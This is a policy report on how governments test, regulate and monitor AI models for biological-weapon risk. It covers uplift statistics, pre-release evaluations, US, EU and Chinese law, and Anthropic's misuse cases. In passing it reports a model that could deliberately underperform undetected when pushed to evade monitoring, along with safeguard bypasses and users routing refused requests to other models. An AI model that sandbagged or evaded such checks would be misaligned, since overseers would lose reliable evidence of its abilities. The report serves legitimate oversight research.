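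A threshold for dangerous capabilities could be based on experts' estimates of how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each step. A computer would combine these estimates in thousands of simulations to reflect the uncertainty. The threshold might be met if the attacker's overall chance of success more than doubled in at least 10% of the simulations, provided that the gains came at the hardest steps. For now, no single biology test covers every step, is accepted across companies and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

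### A statistical rule for uplift

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues used a preset rule, which leaves less room for reinterpretation. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate score each plan on several measures, some on an 11-point scale and others as a probability from 0 to 100%. For both new and revised plans, the gain on a measure must be at least 10% of its scale and statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple tests.

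The correction matters because a study with many measures is likely to produce false alarms. Suppose a study compares ten measures twice each. If the model were useless and the 20 comparisons were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant.

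The table applies the rule to three invented measures. Each is a probability from 0 to 100%, so the smallest gain that counts is 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Gain for new plans | Gain for revised plans | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 points (p = 0.001) | 7 points (p = 0.0005) | No: the second gain is too small |
| B | 12 points (p = 0.03) | 11 points (p = 0.001) | No: the first gain is not significant after correction |
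| C | 13 points (p = 0.001) | 11 points (p = 0.002) | Yes |

One measure like C is enough for a finding of material uplift. The paper's overall verdict also requires the model to give expert-level instruction often enough, provide technical guidance in most of the plans, and produce plans whose estimated chance of success exceeds a level based on historical attacks.

This reduces false alarms but makes missed dangers more likely. The biology comparison for new plans had 49 people with the model and 90 without it. If the standard deviation of their scores were 20 points, a gain would need to be about 11 points to pass the corrected test in the example, and the test would miss a true benefit of that size about half the time. The 10-point minimum can also exclude large relative increases in the risk of unlikely events. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 2% to 8% would quadruple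 the risk, but the 6-point increase would be below the minimum. A government worried about rare catastrophes would want to know the largest increase that the data cannot rule out, as well as whether the result passed the test.

### From a result to a decision

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. Amazon found that one of its models gave material uplift for radiological weapons, so it changed the model's training and content filters, then repeated the tests until the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

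Test results can also lead to changes in a model when no threshold is involved. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone get around the safety checks on DNA orders. With the separate filters turned off, an early version refused only about 2% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, but SecureBio did not want the filters to be the only protection, since a user might get past them or have approved access without them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

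Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined, but the effort required varies widely. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Such safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are open, so the main decision for open-weight models is whether to release them at all.

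### What government testers add

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge. Intelligence and defence agencies may know how past weapons programmes solved their problems and what current groups are trying to do, so they can recognise a dangerous answer that would look harmless to an academic biologist. Hopkins welcomes the US plan for CAISI to develop tests with national security agencies for this reason. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and cover unclassified testing, so the benefit of classified knowledge depends on how well CAISI and those agencies work together.

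A government can also ask every company's models the same questions. Developers choose many of their own tests, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds their results hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common reporting standard, STREAM, for chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, no developer's report fully met it.

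Independent testing matters most where a result is open to interpretation, as with Anthropic's upper threshold. A government tester earns nothing from a model's release, although ministers may want the national AI industry to succeed.

UK AISI has published the more informative results. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025, by which time it had tested more than 30 models. The best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on its biology questions and almost 90% higher on laboratory troubleshooting. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at solving problems shown in laboratory photographs, a task earlier models had done badly. Agents could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete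 design. Non-experts using LLMs had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

UK AISI's newest biology work, from October 2026, concerns biological AI models. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test built with SecureBio that measures how well LLM agents can rebuild a biological AI model from limited public information, as the Frontier Model Forum warned they might. When SecureBio gave the test to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the agent scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, in some cases better than the published models. A second study tested whether developers of open-weight protein models can make them safer by leaving dangerous data out of their training. AISI found that this worked and did little damage to other abilities, but that further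 training could undo it.

Recent biology results from CAISI are hard to find. Its July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published with UK AISI, covers only cyber capabilities.

### What a pre-release test can miss

Many tests have become "saturated", meaning that the best models score too highly for the results to separate them. Easy tests can still help rule out danger, because a model that cannot answer basic questions probably cannot help an attacker much. But every frontier model that UK AISI tests now beats experts at troubleshooting, so developers are losing this method and have to rely more on trials and judgement. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

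Testers often have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. On November 6 it received updated versions close to the ones planned for launch, and it delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio had less than three weeks in total and only one week with the updated versions, which is enough for question sets and agent tasks but far too little for a laboratory trial.

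Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. SecureBio could choose its own methods and try several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. In an earlier assessment of OpenAI models, however, it did not systematically test whether users could get past the safeguards, and could not say how well they would withstand a highly motivated user. According to GovAI, tests tend to focus on the version sold to the general public. Companies may also give approved users a version with fewer restrictions through trusted-access programmes, and these versions are tested less consistently.

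## What must developers tell or show governments today?

SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it, and governments often need a developer's permission too. Officials can learn about a model from documents, such as the developer's safety policy, test results and incident reports, or by examining it themselves. California and the European Union now require the biggest developers to produce these documents. The EU can also demand access to the model, whereas American and British testers rely on agreements that a company could, at least formally, end.

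### Laws that bind developers

The table shows what each law requires developers to send to officials. Some of these laws also require companies to publish information.

| Law | What officials receive | When | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
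| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model qualifies; documents on request; reports of serious incidents | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | Test the model, order changes, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines |
| China's rules on generative AI | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | In practice, before public launch | Order corrections or suspend the service |

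SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build very large models. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

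SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, but excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The law therefore calls for the same comparison as an uplift study, but the developer makes it and chooses the method.

The confidential summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. They matter because a company may use a stronger model internally than any it sells. Incident reports go to the same office, but in biology they will mostly concern harm that has already happened. If a company caught a user seeking help with a pathogen and closed the account, it probably wouldn't have to report the attempt. Officials might learn more from reports of a hundred such attempts than from most published frameworks.

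New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so California's SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which should help legislators write better rules later. The idea is that government bodies then verify the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. So far California relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose, and SB 53 does not let officials demand a model for testing or stop its release.

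The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", mostly those trained with very large amounts of compute. Since August 2025, developers have had to test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

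A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on its risks and test results. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from both accidents and attacks. The Code covers easier access to weapons and greater damage from them, the two dangers that Sandbrink distinguished. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

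GovAI found that developers' biological tests are hard to compare, which is a practical problem for the AI Office. For example, one company might report that novices with its model planned no better than novices with a search engine, while another reports that its model scored below expert virologists on a private set of questions. Both might conclude that the risk is acceptable. An official reading both reports could not tell which model was more dangerous, or whether either would have passed the other company's test. The AI Office could ask for results in a common format such as STREAM, or run the same tests on every model, but it would need enough biologists to do this well.

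China checks public chatbots before launch. Under rules in force since 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm. The accompanying standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial abuses, so regulators probably learn little from a filing about whether a model could help someone with a pathogen.

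China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, and developers don't have to submit anything under it. The version published in September 2025 warns that AI could help extremists learn about biological weapons. It sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to a system's use, intelligence and scale.

China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires approval or registration for high- and medium-risk work. It defines biotechnology research broadly enough that it could cover designing a pathogen on a computer. But the duty would fall on the institution doing the research, so the developer of an AI model used in that research might never have to report anything.

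### The American review window

The US federal government has no comparable law for frontier models. It relies mainly on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that level.

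The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model before the public, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. Officials might therefore have the model for more than 30 days before its public release. Even 30 days would be more than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

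The order does not mention biology. It puts the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security in charge of the framework, and directs them to consult the Commerce Department. The Department of Health and Human Services has no named role. A frontier LLM that is good at biology may well be covered anyway, because the most capable models tend to be good at hacking too. Officials could then test its biological capabilities, but the order does not require them to. A specialised biological AI model would almost certainly not be covered, however dangerous its designs, because it cannot break into a computer network.

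The administration finished the framework in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, described voluntary tests of hacking ability. The White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework on September 10. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, among other things. The framework could contain undisclosed biological tests, but the public evidence points to cybersecurity.

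Some of the secrecy is hard to justify. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, from the free-market R Street Institute to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. University groups, which build most biological AI models, would be even less likely to see it.

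De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to a compromise that US export controls have used for decades. The government publishes technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, but keeps its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for biology by naming the capabilities that trigger a review without revealing the test questions.

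The government can also test models through CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If so, there was at least one exception, because CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, though, and CAISI might not have published an assessment of an American one.

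### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos's hacking ability had caused alarm. The public lost access to both models for 18 days according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), or 19 according to De Mooy. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said openly that the government had asked it to. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration approved it in July.

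Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Lawfare article describes them the same way. The argument is that no single step created a licence, but the steps together had the same effect. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. But at that point a competitor's best products were still offline after two weeks, and few companies would want to risk refusing.

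The legal basis for this pressure is weak. Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system unless an existing or new law authorised it. De Mooy finds that the government has no statutory power to force companies to hand over their models except under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The action against Anthropic relied on export rules, which an essay for the Harvard Law Review calls a strained fit. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

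An emergency order against a model with dangerous biological abilities might raise the same legal doubts. It would also do little about a model whose weights were already public. Conner still thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the restriction, and courts could review it.

### Auditors hired by the companies

In September the administration added another voluntary arrangement, which does mention biology. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord with Trump on September 29. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, including risks from biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and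 an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has the auditor report to the company's board, not to the government, and it creates no new legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may give officials a better view of AI risks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, and had until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers that will cover biosecurity,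 among other subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

In December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first review by its board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

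It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026), citing the American news outlet Semafor, reports that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the new controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time without knowing how much biology the audit should cover.

Checking a company's controls is also different from testing its model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its virology tests, recorded the scores and followed its own policy, without knowing whether the tests were any good. Someone with the right scientific knowledge has to make that judgement.

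### Britain's access without a statute

UK AISI has the expertise but no legal power to make a company cooperate. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has not authorised it to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer. Its access depends on voluntary cooperation, which grew partly out of promises leading companies made at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

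This has worked better than the legal position might suggest, as the institute's published biology results show. Companies benefit when skilled testers find weaknesses before criminals do. Binding powers would not have produced those results without the staff to use them.

But Conner lists as an open question whether the secret American framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to many of the most important models it tests, and British ministers would have no legal way to get it back.

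### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and in what must happen before a release.

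| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous; models would also have to meet government safety standards |

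MONITOR would put the burden on the developer, who could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A slow regulator would delay even harmless models.

FRONTIER prescribes the least, and its lack of federal standards could make biological risks harder to regulate. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' policies and still could not justify a specific biological threshold. Without a threshold, a regulator that wanted to block a model would have to argue each case from scratch, probably against a company with far more data.

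Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release, so they could examine a model that the public might not see for months. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability might help little in biology, where the main worry is a model that does what a malicious user wants.

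SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Active Site's novices began their laboratory work about 18 months ago, and the models they used are already out of date.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and RAISE could remain in force alongside them. SAFE is the only one with a Republican backer. All three concern frontier or advanced models, so they probably wouldn't cover a small biological AI model from a university unless the regulator defined those terms unusually broadly.

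### Should the duties be binding?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for voluntary testing. It endorses a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. CAISI could begin without a new law. The institute fears that even a well-meant legal checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

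Voluntary arrangements can also be changed quickly. Biology tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2025 no longer do so, and a statute that named them would already be out of date. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. In biology, those details could include which models are most dangerous and what they can do. A law that required approval before release would probably face a First Amendment challenge, although courts might uphold it if the procedure were fair.

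The June export controls weaken the political argument, because they show that an administration can create a checkpoint without a licensing law. Anthropic lost access to its market under no published criteria and had no defined way to get it back. A statute could have limited what officials did. Most of De Mooy's proposals for a legitimate review would protect developers. Officials would have a fixed period to examine a model, after which the company could release it unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The company would also receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

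A voluntary system also works worst with the companies that most need testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. A company that expects bad results has the most reason to decline, and one that cooperates may fall weeks behind a rival that does not. Most of the harm from an outbreak would fall on the public rather than on either company. This is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous product, and it is especially strong for pandemics.

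Requiring developers by law to give testers access seems easier to defend than requiring them to pass a particular test. No current biology test is good enough to write into law, but testers with guaranteed access could change their methods when old ones stop working. The government would learn about a dangerous capability while there was still time to act, without having to approve every release. This early warning matters most for open-weight models.

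Officials might not have to do all the testing themselves. FRONTIER and MONITOR would both rely on independent organisations. The EU's Code already asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one known to be safe or when no suitable evaluator is available. The second exception could matter in biology, because GovAI found that a shortage of skilled staff, more than a lack of money, limited how many uplift trials researchers could run. The same people would be in demand as evaluators.

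Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own, so an evaluator who is too critical could lose the next contract. A regulator could reduce this pressure by licensing evaluators, assigning them to companies and collecting their fees through a levy on developers. It could also decide which results evaluators must send to officials, because a warning sent only to a company's board may never reach anyone responsible for public health.

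SecureBio's work for OpenAI suggests that a law would also need to guarantee evaluators early access to the right versions of a model. SecureBio's testers could find the problem with DNA orders because they had a version without the separate filters, and OpenAI could fix it because the model was not yet on sale. A licensed evaluator without such access could easily have missed the problem.

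## How can governments track models already in use or freely available?

A company that runs a model on its own servers is best placed to see what people do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its model Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published such evidence.

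### From a flagged request to a banned account

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, an automatic filter that scans requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says leads also come from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the user did, try to identify who was behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

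In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigators still looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer had set it up to send questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

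Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

A government does not normally receive the requests, the alerts or the investigators' notes, so it learns of a case only when the company decides to pass it on. Anthropic mentions a specific referral to authorities only in the chikungunya case. For the other four, it says only in general terms that it shares intelligence where appropriate. The public waited four months for an account, and that account leaves out the countries and institutions.

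One company can't see the whole case when a user takes refused questions to a competitor's model. In the newsletter article *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which competitor's model received the questions or whether it answered them. A government that heard from both companies could combine what each knows.

### The five cases

| Research | What the safeguards did | Why it was hard to judge |
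|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the original requests | The work could help vaccine makers, but a military institute was to host it |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off Claude's stronger models | It could help scientists spot a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create one |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | Let it through; Claude Opus 5 helped draft a full grant application in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken the virus |
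| A collection of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Let most of it through | The researcher wanted new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the toxins cause paralysis |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | The researcher described medical aims, but told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Headlines about "blocked" misuse, such as the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), describe only part of what happened. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as intended. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from developing known weapons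 that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were professional scientists working on new molecules.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens already circulate and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is not conclusive, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications and funding, their institution's affiliations, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

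An intelligence agency may have much of that information, while an AI company has little of it but does have the conversations. This difference seems a better reason for sharing cases than any expectation that a chat log will reveal a plot.

Even the users' secrecy was ambiguous. Koblentz said that hiding one's identity or location can be a sign of a weapons program, but that scientists might also do it to get the best tools for their careers. Honest researchers may also be working for a weapons program without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

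Outsiders can easily misread the science too. Gounder describes the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences, but Anthropic says the applicants planned to identify the genes that let the viruses do this and show that deleting one made the virus less harmful.

The five cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would not have found a lone attacker with no link to a state. Anthropic said it banned the users in the two toxin cases because they were in countries it does not serve, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their account.

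### What should a company have to report?

Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish its findings. California's incident-reporting rules probably did not cover these cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures but called it "more serious bad news" that no federal policy requires developers to evaluate frontier or biological AI models for biological risks to national security.

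A law requiring such reports would have to define what triggers one. Anthropic might have reported none of the five if companies had to report only users who intended harm. A requirement to report everything a classifier blocked would have sent officials many false alarms and still missed most of the last three cases.

Monitoring LLM use can produce far more false alerts than real ones because so few users want a weapon. If a million people use an LLM for biology and ten of them want a weapon, a classifier that catches 90% of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would still leave about 100 false alerts.

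False alarms can also stop legitimate work. Interviews reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggest that safeguards often restrict harmless uses of the LLM agents that now run biological software for researchers.

A better trigger for reporting might be a completed investigation. A company would report a case once its staff had concluded that the work involved a listed capability of concern and that the user had hidden who or where they were. This rule would probably have covered the chikungunya and bird flu cases, and perhaps the orthopoxvirus one. But a company that never investigates would have nothing to report, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

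Monitoring at that standard would reduce privacy. Some customers use Claude under "zero data retention", so nobody stores their conversations afterwards. Hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want this. However, the chikungunya platform relied on such a service, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners offering the same terms. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to find misuse, and need information about users' accounts and institutions to tell whether those users are legitimate.

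Scientists may reasonably be uneasy about that. In the fifth case, Anthropic could read quarterly progress reports from another country's research programme, and the company remarks that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets valuable for defence. The same access would expose unpublished ideas from any laboratory that uses Claude. A narrower rule could require companies to keep only flagged conversations, for a fixed period, and to give officials an investigation's findings without the full logs. This would protect most users but would miss projects, like the venom collection, that a classifier mostly lets through.

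### When the weights are public

None of this monitoring covers private copies of open-weight models. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that nobody can contain these models after release.

Open LLMs lag the best closed ones by four months in general ability, according to an Epoch AI estimate from May. The estimate is cited in *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. If biology follows the same pattern, a kind of misuse that a company first notices in January could be possible on a private copy of an open model by May.

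Outside testers can at least measure what released LLMs can do. SecureBio runs a public dashboard that tracks models from nine companies over more than three years. It combines scores from more than a dozen measures into a single index of biological capability, and also measures how well the models' safeguards work.

Specialised biological AI models are too numerous for this treatment, and people keep altering them. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave Evo 2 extra training and recovered a modest form of an ability that its developers had tried to leave out. A list of original releases would miss such changes. Of the 253 adapted models in Epoch AI's database, 58 build on one family of protein models, ESM-2, so officials could start by tracking adaptations of a few popular base models.

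Officials who find a dangerous open model could still warn companies that sell DNA, bring forward work on a vaccine or ask the developer not to publish the next version. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, similarly suggests that the UK may need to improve society's ability to cope with widespread access to more capable models.

Without user records, a government has to piece together a picture from indirect signals.

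| Signal | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and published code | New models, their purpose and who can use them | Unpublished company models; many others are already public when the paper appears |
| Training compute | Unusually large projects | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Grant conditions | University projects at the planning stage | Work that companies or foreign funders pay for |
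| New datasets | Abilities that may soon become possible | Private data, and abilities learned from unexpected data |

Training compute is the weakest of these signals in biology. Epoch AI could estimate it for only a small share of the models in its database. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that the compute used for biology models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Yet developers released almost as many biological AI models in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A government tracking only compute would have seen the field slow down while the number of models was rising quickly.

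Grants could give governments the earliest notice of new models because universities build most of them. A funder could ask applicants whether they plan to train a model on pathogen data, and ask again before they release it. That would add two questions to forms that researchers already fill in. But about 29% of the models whose developers Epoch AI could identify came from organisations in more than one country, so researchers might have to report to several funders or could find one that doesn't ask.

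### The Global Risk Index

The most detailed public attempt to rate these models is the 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the team built it.

The researchers first defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 890 models in the scientific literature, experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45. The total is 1,131 models from 76 countries, although Chan and colleagues give the index's total as 1,107. The team judged that 367 models might have frontier capabilities. It chose 57 of these for close assessment, aiming for a range of tasks, designs and misusable capabilities.

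Each of the 57 models received a combined score based on those capabilities and on how mature and available the model was. The researchers rated 13 models (23%) Red and recommended action on them. Another 15 (26%), rated Amber, needed case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. Because the 57 were hand-picked from leading models, the 23% figure can't be generalized to all 1,131.

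The much-quoted finding that eight of the 13 Red models were fully open source also needs care, because availability counts towards the score and makes an open model more likely to be rated Red. More telling, the index found no correlation between a model's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers did not, on the whole, restrict access to the more dangerous models. Of the 57 models, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

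Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues observe in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the models it assessed. This denies attackers a list of models to seek out, but it also means that other scientists cannot check the ratings and that a university deciding whether to host a model cannot look up its colour.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in 2024 that such risk assessments need fewer resources than testing each model, so they can cover many more models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that governments begin the same way, with assessments based on published literature and voluntary guidelines for developers. The index is best treated as an initial screening. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the highest-priority models, which would show whether the ratings are right.

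### Epoch AI's survey of safeguards

Epoch AI asked the simpler question of whether the developers of far more models had reported doing anything to prevent misuse. Its first survey, by Villalobos and Atanasov, covered more than 360 models and found safeguards in fewer than 3%. Its larger survey, which covers models released since September 2024, found them in 3.2% of 1,196.

Most of the few models with safeguards were frontier LLMs, 95% of which had them. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had safeguards. Most of those 17 had received extra safety training, about a third had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data, and only one or so checked requests or outputs while running. Epoch AI did not assess how well any of these measures worked.

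The survey also shows that much of this tracking can be automated. A search of academic databases found about 34,000 candidate papers. One LLM screened the titles and abstracts, and an LLM then read the full texts of those that passed. Another extracted details such as the training data, the safeguards and who could use each model. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every model for which they reported a safeguard.

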